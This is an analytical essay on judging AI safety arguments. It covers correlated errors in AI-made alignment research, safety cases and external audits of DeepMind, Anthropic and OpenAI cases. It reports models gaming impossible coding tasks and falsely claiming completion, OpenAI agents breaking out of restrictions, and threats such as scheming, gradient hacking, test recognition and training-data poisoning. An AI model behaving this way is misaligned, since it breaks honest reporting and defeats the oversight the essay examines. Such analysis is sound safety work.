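The cap is strict only if the failed assumption makes the studies useless. If an unsafe model got favourable results 80% of the time after the failure, and a safe one still got them 90% of the time, ten studies would give a ratio of about 32, and more studies would continue to help. But the reader would have to estimate how much value, if any, the studies had kept after a failure that nobody had noticed.

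### How correct papers can mislead together

Bowkis and colleagues think that automated alignment research could go wrong in this way even if no AI system tries to sabotage it. They distinguish two mechanisms. In an output-level failure, a research paper is wrong and its reviewers don't notice. In an aggregation-level failure, every paper is correct up to its stated uncertainty, but whoever combines the papers misjudges how their uncertainties are related.

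Their example of the second is ten papers, each with evidence that the next AI agent isn't scheming. All ten might rely on the persona selection model to understand the agent. This is roughly the theory that a language model learns to play many characters and that later training selects one of them. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers could be misleading at once. Bowkis and colleagues give no numbers, but the ten-study calculation shows how large the effect could be.

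They trace correlated uncertainty to the agents, the human reviewers and the research process. Agents trained with the same reward model, a system that scores answers during training, will inherit its biases. Reviewers may all overlook the same kind of flaw. Researchers may use the same method or concept without comparing the alternatives.

Some of these links are easy to spot, such as two papers using the same technique to examine a model's internals. A reviewer can miss others even after comparing every pair of papers. Suppose that either all three papers in a set are wrong or only the first, only the second, or only the third is, and that these four possibilities are equally likely. Each paper is wrong half the time, and any two are both wrong a quarter of the time, as they would be if the papers were independent. But all three are wrong a quarter of the time, twice as often as if they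 were independent.

The chance that several results fail together can also change. Many papers might reasonably ignore gradient hacking, in which a model deliberately influences its own training, because current models can't do it. If the next model can, the conclusions of all those papers could fail together, even without a new mistake in any of them.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-made research to be more correlated than human research because the agents may share weights, training data and training methods. Ten AI teams could even be copies of one model. AI systems will probably also produce many more papers, so there will be more connections between them to miss. An agent could choose a few important papers for people to combine, but they would have to trust its choice. Another proposal is to replace the large body of research with a few new studies.

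They also argue that reviewers will find errors in AI-made papers harder to spot. If developers train agents on human approval, the agents learn to avoid mistakes that people notice, and the remaining errors are disproportionately ones that people miss. Reviewers may not think to look for some mistakes. For example, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py` and so reveal to the tested model what the test is for. Later, people may not be able to follow the agents' arguments at all.

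The paper cites developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks as evidence of output-level failures in current systems. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that models misreport their work when they can't do it, but not that reviewers would miss this. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are currently easy to catch.

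In most fields, as with the ether, later work exposes errors that reviewers missed. A researcher trying to make a model more capable can train it, score it and quickly see whether the change worked, but nobody can safely test a possibly dangerous system by putting it where it could do serious harm. Even Carlsmith, the more optimistic of the two sides, notes that evaluation mistakes in other fields might do less harm.

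I find the argument about combining evidence convincing as a warning, but it is conceptual and doesn't measure how correlated AI-made papers are, or how often people who combine them reach wrong conclusions. The point about feedback also applies less to today's models, whose misbehaviour is often visible and rarely catastrophic, than to the much more capable systems that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

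### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Engineers have tested a similar independence assumption in software. In N-version programming, several people separately write versions of the same program, and the computer runs them all and takes the majority answer. If each version independently fails on one input in 1,000, two particular versions will both fail on only one in a million.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, with instructions not to discuss the work. Each program decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After a program had passed 200 random acceptance tests, the researchers ran it on the same million random inputs as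 the others and compared its output with that of a carefully tested reference program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed together, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed.

Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically valid but gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. Contact between the students probably doesn't explain the shared faults, because in the researchers' preliminary analysis every one of them occurred at both universities. Inexperience doesn't seem to explain them either, because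 the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of them.

About half of the faults affected two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Testing may also remove unusual mistakes more easily than common ones. If the second explanation is right, even a good review of research could remove most individual errors and still leave the shared ones.

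Using several programs can still help. No input caused more than eight of the 27 programs to fail, so a majority vote of all of them would have been right every time. But voting may help less than the independence formula predicts, which matters most to an engineer who has only two or three versions. The experiment was also limited to short programs, of 327 to 1,004 lines, that all solved the same problem. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the work, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had made inaccurate statements about it.

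Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing can't establish that programs fail independently when reliability has to be extremely high. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs. If their failures are independent, they will fail together once in 10 billion runs, and engineers would need tens of billions of runs to check this. With that many runs, they could measure the combined system's reliability directly and wouldn't need to assume independence. Evaluators have the same difficulty with rare, dangerous acts by AI systems.

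### Shared errors in language models

According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), N-version programming used to be expensive, but language models have made code cheap, and people are experimenting with it again. Whether ten AI-written versions of a program, or ten AI-written studies, are better than one depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models tested on questions with three wrong answers each, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong answers. Among 349 models tested on questions that mostly had ten answer options, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choice.

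Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often with one another, even after the researchers allowed for these similarities. Part of this agreement may be an artefact, since some published benchmarks have errors in their answer keys. When the key is wrong, two good models can both give the right answer and be counted as making the same mistake. That would inflate the agreement between accurate models in particular, though I doubt it explains the whole gap.

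*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models it tested got wrong. All 37 chose the same wrong answer on one of these questions, and 36 did on six others. An error in the answer key is an obvious possible explanation for cases this extreme, and the models are now old.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weaker models could have lowered the vote's accuracy, so this comparison alone doesn't prove much. But 15 models that made errors independently and were each right only 70% of the time would reach about 95% by majority vote. On 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a user without the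 answer key couldn't have known which one to believe.

Shared errors also make models less reliable at checking each other. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers, and each grader overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself. When a grader and the model it graded made the same mistake, the grader marked the wrong answer as correct. An AI reviewer prone to the same mistakes as an AI author could likewise miss an error, and its approval would look like independent confirmation.

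These studies are good evidence that language models' errors are far from independent. They are much weaker evidence that AI-made research is more correlated than human research, because they compare models with chance, not with people. Kim and colleagues cite one study that did include people, in which models' answers to creative tasks resembled one another more than people's answers did. But in the previous section's example, the AI agents that analysed a single dataset varied about as much as human teams did. Varied conclusions can still share an error, but this result is some reason to doubt that copies of a model always produce the same research. A more direct test would give the same research questions to human and AI teams and compare how often the teams in each group make the same mistake.

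### Can readers simply trust AI research less?

When Bowkis and colleagues posted a summary of their paper on the online forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that they worry too much about misjudged probabilities and too little about bad evidence. The commenter reasoned that people who know that AI-made papers contain hidden mistakes will give them less weight. Millions of such papers might then change people's minds only as much as thousands written by humans, so the main harm would be wasted effort rather than false confidence.

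This is a reasonable prediction about how people will treat a single paper, but discounting each paper separately doesn't fix the problem of combining them. A reader needs to discount the whole body of research for what its papers share. In the ten-study example, a cautious reader might cut each study's likelihood ratio from 3 to 1.5. Ten studies would still give her 1.5^10, or about 58, when the correct ratio is 10. With 100 studies she would be far too confident, because the product grows without limit for any fixed ratio above 1, while the correct ratio stays at 10.

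Someone replying to this commenter asked whether better software could help readers judge AI-made work. A prototype displays each project's hypothesis, a script that reruns the work, and any datasets or assumptions it shares with other projects. If three projects use the same dataset, a reader can see that a fault in it would affect all three. The person building the prototype had not yet found a version useful to them. Such a display could show recorded dependencies, but it would probably miss assumptions that nobody thought to write down.

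Another commenter compared the problem to the pricing of mortgage-backed securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks used a formula called the Gaussian copula to estimate how likely many borrowers were to default together. They estimated the correlations from a period when house prices had only risen, so the estimates failed when prices fell. In the commenter's view, better aggregation would probably not have helped, because nobody working within that framework had an incentive to question it. The example supports Bowkis and colleagues' warning about correlation, but also suggests that even a careful model of the correlations can fail if all the data come from one set of conditions. Tests of AI models too weak to cause serious harm could have the same limitation.

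An engineer who verifies physical AI systems, such as robots, thought Bowkis and colleagues had overstated the size of the difficult part. Engineers in that field list the situations that matter, measure how many of them the tests have covered, and keep searching for missing kinds of situation. Used on AI models, this method would replace part of a vague overall judgement with something measurable. It would help to judge whether the company's ten experiments cover the ways a hidden goal could show itself. But the engineer said that the method doesn't address correlated evidence, and that the hardest part may be systems that change their behaviour because somebody is measuring it.

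### Adding a different kind of evidence

Ten similar studies can all depend on the same false assumption, and a natural remedy is to add evidence that doesn't depend on it. Safety engineers call this a multi-legged argument. Each leg supports the same claim with its own evidence, assumptions and reasoning. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* suggests that diverse sub-arguments might make high confidence easier to reach.

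The invented company's ten experiments could form two legs. Most of them observe the model's behaviour and rely on the assumption that the model doesn't recognise the tests. The sixth, the detector of internal signs of deception, could still work if the model recognised the tests, but it relies on the assumption that deception looks the same inside different models. Suppose the first assumption has a 10% chance of being false and the second has a 20% chance. If the two are independent, there is a 2% chance that both are false, and the cap on the likelihood ratio rises from 10 to 50, provided each leg would be conclusive if its assumption were true.

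It is again doubtful that the two assumptions are independent, because a more capable model might both recognise tests better and represent deception in an unfamiliar way. If the second assumption fails half the time when the first one does, both fail 5% of the time, and the cap is only 20. The second leg is still worth having, but it adds much less than it would if the assumptions were independent.

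*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) mathematically analyzes a two-legged argument for the claim that a safety system fails less than once in every 1,000 times it is needed. One leg consists of tests in which the system never failed. It depends on the oracle, the means of deciding whether each output was correct. The other leg is a formal verification, which depends on the specification. If the specification is wrong, the oracle is more likely to be wrong too, since both may rest on the same mistaken ideas.

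In a reasonably plausible example, adding a second leg to the argument cut the remaining doubt to a third of what it was with one leg. That gain is worthwhile, but far smaller than simply multiplying the doubts might suggest. Two independent legs that each leave 10% doubt would seem to leave only 1% together, but Littlewood and Wright warn against claims of that kind.

They also found that an entirely favourable second leg can lower confidence in the system. An example with invented numbers shows one way this can happen under their assumptions. In this example, 900 of 1,000 systems have a correct specification and 100 have an incorrect one. Verification passes only systems that never fail if the specification is correct, but passes every system if it is incorrect. Whenever the specification is wrong, the oracle is also wrong and every system passes its tests. An accurate oracle always catches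 an unsafe system.

| Specification | Kind of system | Number | Pass the tests | Also pass verification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | Never fails | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Correct | Fails rarely enough to be safe | 720 | 720 | 0 |
| Correct | Unsafe | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Incorrect | Safe enough | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Incorrect | Unsafe | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 910 | 190 |

Of the 910 systems that pass the tests, 50 are unsafe, or about 5.5%. The same 50 are among the 190 that also pass verification, so about 26% of those are unsafe. Few systems are good enough to pass verification against a correct specification, so a pass is often a sign that the specification is wrong, in which case the test results also mean little. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether such cases arise when experts judge real systems. When a safety result is perfect, it is still worth asking whether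 a broken test is more likely than a perfect model.

### What Bayesian networks can and cannot supply

Littlewood and Wright used a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each uncertain quantity is a node and arrows connect it to the quantities that directly affect it. Each node has a table of probabilities, which a computer can use to calculate how an observation about one node should change beliefs about the others. Bowkis and colleagues mention Bayesian networks as a possible way to map correlations in evidence about alignment. They say existing methods for splitting a hard question into easier ones have no good way to recombine correlated answers.

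Drawing the network forces people to state which things they consider independent. Littlewood and Wright's network has only six nodes, but an expert who accepts it is committed to 26 basic statements about independence, and several are easy to misread. One is that the test and verification results are independent given the system's exact failure rate and whether the specification is correct. The results may not be independent if we know only that the failure rate is above one in 1,000, because a system just above that rate is more likely to pass both than one far above it.

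The "independent" calculation for the ten studies left this out. It used a 30% chance that an unsafe model passes each study, but unsafe models can differ. Suppose half of them pass each study 50% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The average is still 30%, but the chance that an unsafe model passes all ten is now about 0.05%, 83 times as high as before, and the likelihood ratio drops from 59,000 to about 700. The ten results are correlated even though no assumption has failed, because some unsafe models are harder to catch than others.

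A network also shows which disagreements matter. If one reviewer thinks the shared assumption in the ten studies has a 1% chance of being false and another thinks 30%, the first should put the chance that the model is unsafe at about 1% and the second at about 23%. They can then look for evidence about that assumption instead of arguing about the ten results.

But even Littlewood and Wright's deliberately simple model needs 12 numbers, including the chance that the specification and the oracle are both wrong. A safety system with a long history might provide data on some of them, but for a new AI model most would come from expert judgement. The experts also have to decide which nodes to include. If they left the shared assumption out of the network for the ten studies, the calculation would be correct for their diagram, but it would put the chance that the model is unsafe at 0.002%.

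## Auditing a safety argument claim by claim

Littlewood and Wright analysed a safety argument with only two legs. Engineers responsible for a reactor or an aircraft may have to track hundreds of claims. Many do so in a safety case, which sets out the steps from the evidence to the conclusion so that reviewers can examine them one at a time. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers took an interest in them.

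### From the top claim to the evidence

A safety case starts with a top claim about the whole system and divides it into sub-claims until each is specific enough for evidence to support it directly. Engineers usually draw the result as a tree. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), rectangles stand for claims, parallelograms for the reasoning that divides a claim into smaller ones, and circles for evidence. The claims-argument-evidence notation (CAE) has the same three elements but uses different symbols for them.

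Suppose the invented company wants its own programmers to use its model. A small safety case might look like this:

- Top claim: the model is safe enough for our programmers to use.
  - Reasoning: it could cause serious harm by misusing access, planting flaws in programs or leaking data, and it will do none of these.
    - Claim A: it will not misuse its access.
      - Evidence: it never used the administrator password in 500 simulated jobs.
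    - Claim B: it will not plant flaws in programs.
      - Evidence: auditors found no planted flaw in 300 programs.
    - Claim C: it cannot send data outside the company.
      - Evidence: the firewall blocked all 1,000 test messages.

A reviewer can use local checks for the three items of evidence by replaying the jobs, repeating the audit and resending the messages. Claims A, B and C all go further than their evidence, so the reviewer has to judge an interpretive step for each. The reviewer also has to judge whether the argument for the top claim is complete, because it works only if the three claims cover every way the model could cause serious harm. They don't cover ordinary programming mistakes, and the model could make one that destroys a customer's records even if all three claims are true.

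### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) sets out a stricter way to write safety cases. It limits arguments to five kinds of step, called blocks, and requires each step to have side-claims stating the conditions under which it is valid.

| Block | What the step does | A side-claim the company would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decomposition | Divides a claim into parts | The three kinds of harm are the only ones, including in combination |
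| Substitution | Replaces one thing with an equivalent | The tested model behaves like the one the programmers will use |
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "Safe enough" means less than one serious incident in ten years |
| Calculation | Works out one value from others | The formula's assumptions hold for this model |
| Evidence incorporation | Moves from a record to what it shows | The logs record every use of the password |

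With the side-claims in place, most of the argument becomes deductive, meaning that if the sub-claims and side-claims are true, the claim above them must be true. Bloomfield and Rushby allow weaker steps only where the author can't avoid them. Any remaining doubt is then about whether particular statements are true. In the company's case, a reviewer who vaguely felt that something was missing from the tree can now point to the side-claim for decomposition, which is false because the ordinary programming mistake is a counterexample.

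Carroll's regress is harmless here because, once the side-claims are listed, the only premise left to add is a truth of logic. The hard part is finding out whether the side-claims are true.

Assurance 2.0 also requires authors to search for defeaters, which are reasons that would undermine a step if true. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a log in which the model misuses a password. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim, such as signs that the model recognised the simulation. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) adds that authors can reduce their confirmation bias by writing a counter-case, a full argument for the opposite conclusion.

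The authors then gather evidence about each defeater and either refute it or openly accept it as a residual doubt. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, a safety case isn't complete until they have done this for every potential defeater. The goal is what Bloomfield and Rushby call indefeasibility, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision.

This standard is demanding, but reviewers can only apply it to defeaters that somebody has thought of. They can confirm that the authors answered all 40 defeaters on a list, but they can't tell from the list alone whether there is a forty-first. To rule that out, the authors would need a further claim, "we have found every defeater", which would need its own evidence and could have its own defeaters. Even with this limit, Assurance 2.0 turns many hidden steps into statements that people can check.

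A checklist of known defeater types helps. Gohar and Hunter found that engineers had no structured way to search for defeaters, so in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) they sorted defeaters from real cases into seven broad categories. But a checklist drawn from past cases is probably least useful for a new kind of system, such as one that might behave differently because somebody is testing it.

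### Fallacies in three real safety cases

There is some evidence of how well careful readers find the flaws in a safety argument. In 2006 Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, had two reviewers independently read three industrial safety cases and mark faulty reasoning. (Knight is the same John Knight who tested the 27 programs with Leveson.)

| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Total |
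| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically in European airspace | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Managing all European air traffic as one system | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

(The last row leaves out a comment by reviewer A that both reviewers later agreed did not identify a fallacy.)

Many of the flaws were in places where every local check would have succeeded. One claim in the first safety case was that there was enough direct evidence that the flight crew training design was valid. Three of the four premises given for this claim stated only that somebody had specified various aspects of the training. A reviewer could have confirmed all three by opening the specifications, without learning anything about whether the design was any good.

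Both reviewers found the same error in the safety case for European air traffic as a whole. Its conclusion that the airspace was safe rested on each region being safe, and it left out what happens when a controller in one region hands an aircraft over to a controller in the next. Greenwell and colleagues call this error fallacious composition. The conclusion could be false even if every regional argument were correct.

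The reviewers' disagreement also gives a rough estimate of how many fallacies they both missed. In the air traffic case, reviewer B found 4 of the 10 fallacies that reviewer A found. If B also found 40% of all the fallacies in the argument, B's total of 8 suggests there were about 20. The combined list has 14, so both reviewers would have missed about 6. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. The estimate assumes that all the fallacies were equally easy to find. If some were hard for everybody, the real number was probably higher.

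Even this rough estimate is impossible for the case about vertical distances. A and B, who both had some training in logic, read the same nine pages of diagrams. All four findings they shared belong to one category, and nearly all the flaws in that category repeated a single bad inference. In the other categories, A found 10 fallacies and B found 3, with no overlap.

This is decent evidence that one careful reading isn't enough, but the study was small. The researchers chose cases that people without specialist knowledge could follow, and the two about air traffic were preliminary. They judged only the arguments, not the systems, so we don't know whether any of the flaws made anyone less safe. The reviewers didn't object to everything. The waste case claims that the clay will be stable enough for at least ten million years, and both found it the most convincing of the three.

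Greenwell and colleagues turned their findings into a list of 33 fallacies for safety engineers to watch for. One is arguing from ignorance, such as claiming that no other hazards exist because nobody has found any. They don't count this as a fallacy if the author can point to a sufficiently thorough search. The same rule is sensible for lists of defeaters, though someone has to judge whether the search was thorough enough.

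### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely leaked and touched a hot air duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had largely written the aircraft's safety case only a few years earlier.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official Nimrod Review (2009), called the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved had assumed that the aircraft must be safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems presented its part as complete, although it had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without reading BAE's reports.

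The Nimrod's list of hazards included the fire danger from the hot duct, but the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft had rated it as tolerable, even though fuel leaks were common in the fleet. The main problem was that rating, not a gap in the list. A competent check of that one entry against the maintenance records could have exposed the mistake. The case therefore shows what can happen when nobody checks the individual claims, rather than how sound claims can add up to an unsound argument.

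Haddon-Cave also warned about the notations, because an author who starts by writing "the aircraft is safe" in the top box can easily look for evidence to support it when the task is to find out what could go wrong. He recommended calling the documents "risk cases". Bloomfield and Rushby's defeaters and counter-cases are a more structural remedy for the same bias, though they also depend on people who want to find problems.

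### An outside audit of Google DeepMind's safety case

Researchers have now tried this kind of audit on a safety argument about an AI model. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming. Its core is short:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both the stealth of a top human expert and basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in.
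2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. Therefore it cannot cause severe harm in this way.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Google DeepMind supported the second premise with tests, which it released publicly.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six people examined the argument using Assurance 2.0. They praised its clarity but found missing side-claims, unresolved defeaters and undefined terms. The most basic undefined term was "severe harm", which they had to define themselves, for example as losses above $1 billion from a single incident. They also couldn't tell whether "the model" included the tools and memory around it, or whether "internal deployment" meant deployment to a few research teams or to a company with about 185,000 employees.

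The reviewers mainly criticized the first premise. Google DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from doing severe damage, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. The paper labelled its support for this "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short analogy. They offered two counterexamples, neither of which involved stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

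The CrowdStrike example is fairly strong, since estimated losses in the UK alone came to $2 billion or more. Knight Capital's losses fell short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both incidents were accidents, whereas Google DeepMind was writing about deliberate harm. Still, the premise depends on ordinary oversight being able to stop damaging changes, and oversight that misses a damaging accident might also miss deliberate harm that looks like one.

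The reviewers spent about four person-months on this one case, with little access to the developer. Many of their findings came from checks anyone could repeat, such as opening a cited source to see whether it supports the sentence that cites it. But they also had to make their own list of ways a model could cause severe harm, and they had no proof that it was complete.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reuses parts of Google DeepMind's argument in a safety case about a company it calls RobotCorp. A table lists defeaters by the part of the argument each one targets, and some remain open. One is that an AI system might use strategies no human would think of, in which case comparing it with humans understates the risk. Many of these defeaters would defeat an argument that relied only on the model's lack of capability, but they weaken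 this one less because it relies mainly on oversight and other safeguards. A reviewer therefore can't judge how serious a defeater is from the targeted claim alone.

### Putting a number on confidence

Several researchers have proposed ways to calculate a single figure for how much confidence a safety case deserves, which would be convenient for decision-makers. They typically assign a number to each piece of evidence and combine the numbers up the tree of claims.

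Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed such proposals in *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017). They found that proponents usually defended a technique with one example in which it gave a plausible answer, and rarely tested it by experiment or against historical cases. Graydon and Holloway then produced examples in which the techniques gave implausible answers. They concluded that researchers need to validate the techniques before anyone uses them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

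Two simple rules for combining confidence in separate claims, averaging and multiplying, illustrate how this can go wrong. Suppose a system is safe only if ten hazards are all under control. Reviewers are 99% confident about nine of them and know that the tenth is uncontrolled. Averaging gives 89%, even though the system is certainly unsafe. Multiplying correctly gives zero, but its result also depends on how the author divides the argument. If reviewers give each claim 95%, the product is about 90% when the argument is divided into two claims and about 60% when the same argument is divided into ten.

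Bloomfield and Rushby also hold that confidence can't be reduced to a single measurement. Two reviewers of Google DeepMind's case tried to measure how strongly each test result supported its claim. They found that this made them examine the evidence from new angles, but that the numbers weren't directly useful.

Reviewers can still use numbers to find the claim a conclusion depends on, as in the calculation with ten studies, but numbers are least trustworthy as a final score.

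### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The research organisation METR has reviewed several reports in which the AI company Anthropic argues that the catastrophic risk from its models is very low. METR's reviewers use words rather than numbers to grade each major claim separately on whether Anthropic provided enough information, whether the reasoning was rigorous, and whether they agree with the claim. Readers can therefore see when the reviewers agree with a claim but don't think Anthropic has shown it to be true.

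#### October 2025

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic had listed nine pathways by which a model could help cause a later catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of future models, and argued that each contributed little risk.

METR graded the nine claims about pathways and separately graded a tenth, that low risk on all nine means low risk overall. This tenth claim restates the company's statement S. It combines arithmetic with a judgement that no other pathway matters. If each of the nine pathways had at most a 0.1% chance of leading to catastrophe (an invented figure), the union bound would put their total at no more than 0.9%. METR agreed with the claim and found no problem with its rigour or information, but the review explains only METR's objections, so readers can't see why METR considered nine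 pathways enough.

Anthropic also relied on three general claims about Opus 4. One was that the model couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks. METR objected that Anthropic hadn't specified which tasks counted as complex, and that this vagueness had led to overconfident conclusions elsewhere in the report, including about how likely the model was to misbehave.

Some of the most useful checking happened outside the report, when METR gave Anthropic a list of assumptions and asked whether each was true. One concerned whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, which would make that reasoning less reliable evidence. Anthropic first replied that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

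METR ended up with three significant objections, down from six in an earlier version of its review, and agreed that the risk was low. It also recommended that Anthropic say which pieces of evidence would change the conclusion if they were wrong. This information is useful in any safety argument because reviewers can use it to decide where to spend their time.

#### March and May 2026

In March 2026, METR was less satisfied with Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it found several sub-claims weak and thought they needed more analysis and experiments. It also said it would have been less confident if people hadn't already used the model for weeks without major incidents.

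The gap between argument and conclusion was widest in May. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines the premise, inference and conclusion at the core of the argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development.

| Part of the argument | Rigour | Does METR agree? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Yes |
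| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from such automation is very low | Significant issues | Yes |

METR had two objections to the inference. Anthropic had looked mainly at AI research because it assumed models would automate it before other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an argument for it. METR also pointed out that AI progress could speed up enormously without full automation, for instance if models ran all the experiments while people still chose the overall direction. The risk could then be high even if the premise were true.

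The evidence for the premise was weak as well. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer they could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Even if all 16 had chosen it and were right, the chance could have been as high as 49%, which would not support a conclusion of "very low".

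Five of the 16 didn't choose that answer at first. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Anyone with the survey responses could have caught this with a local check. Seeing that "below 50%" can't support "very low" takes a fairly easy judgement about the inference.

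METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risk but found its evidence inadequate to establish it. METR agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research during months of public use. Based on the original report alone, it would probably have disagreed.

Evidence from public use reasonably supports a claim about Opus 4.6, but a company can't have that evidence when deciding whether to release a model, so the safety argument has to be good enough without it. Months without a reported catastrophe are also better evidence about common problems than about rare ones.

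These audits also had limits. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the May review. It didn't use the veto or remove anything, but METR wants companies in future audits to have control only over confidential details. In October, METR had permission to interview employees to check Anthropic's answers, but had spoken to only one by the time it published.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

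Developers usually discuss safety cases in connection with releasing a model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The proposal followed a series of incidents in which OpenAI's agents had broken out of their restrictions. In a reinforcement learning run, a model learns from scores for its own attempts at tasks and can do damage before anyone considers releasing it. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

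The review it describes is mostly internal. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, several senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would examine the safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. The executives in charge of the run would be accountable for the safety case, and their performance reviews would reflect how well they handled it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the use of models inside or outside the company.

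Individual vetoes are a good idea because an objector doesn't have to persuade a majority. But a veto only helps if somebody notices the flaw, and leaders of one company may share blind spots and an interest in finishing the run. The guidelines partly address this by calling for audits and for written dissents that explain in advance how a run could go wrong. These serve the same purpose as a search for defeaters.

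Under the guidelines, developers should also consider whether their account of the remaining risks is complete. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) welcomes the proposal but worries about its reliance on lists. He doubts that doing everything on the list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He gives little argument for this, but the doubt is reasonable, since a developer could complete every item without showing that together they make the run safe.

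By November OpenAI had started using safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

OpenAI also brought in four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, to complement its safety cases. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that Apollo will assess:

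- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not lead them to do so.
- They have not attempted it during use inside the company.
- If they reasoned about it, people would be able to detect that reasoning.

The claims aren't independent. A clean record of internal use is much better evidence if the fourth claim is true, so a reviewer who grades the third without considering the fourth could easily be too generous. The list also lacks a fifth claim, that the other four together make the model safe enough to train and use.

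Apollo's terms are better in one respect than those METR had with Anthropic. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo will also publish a list of the questions it could not assess.

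## Splitting a claim into questions people can judge

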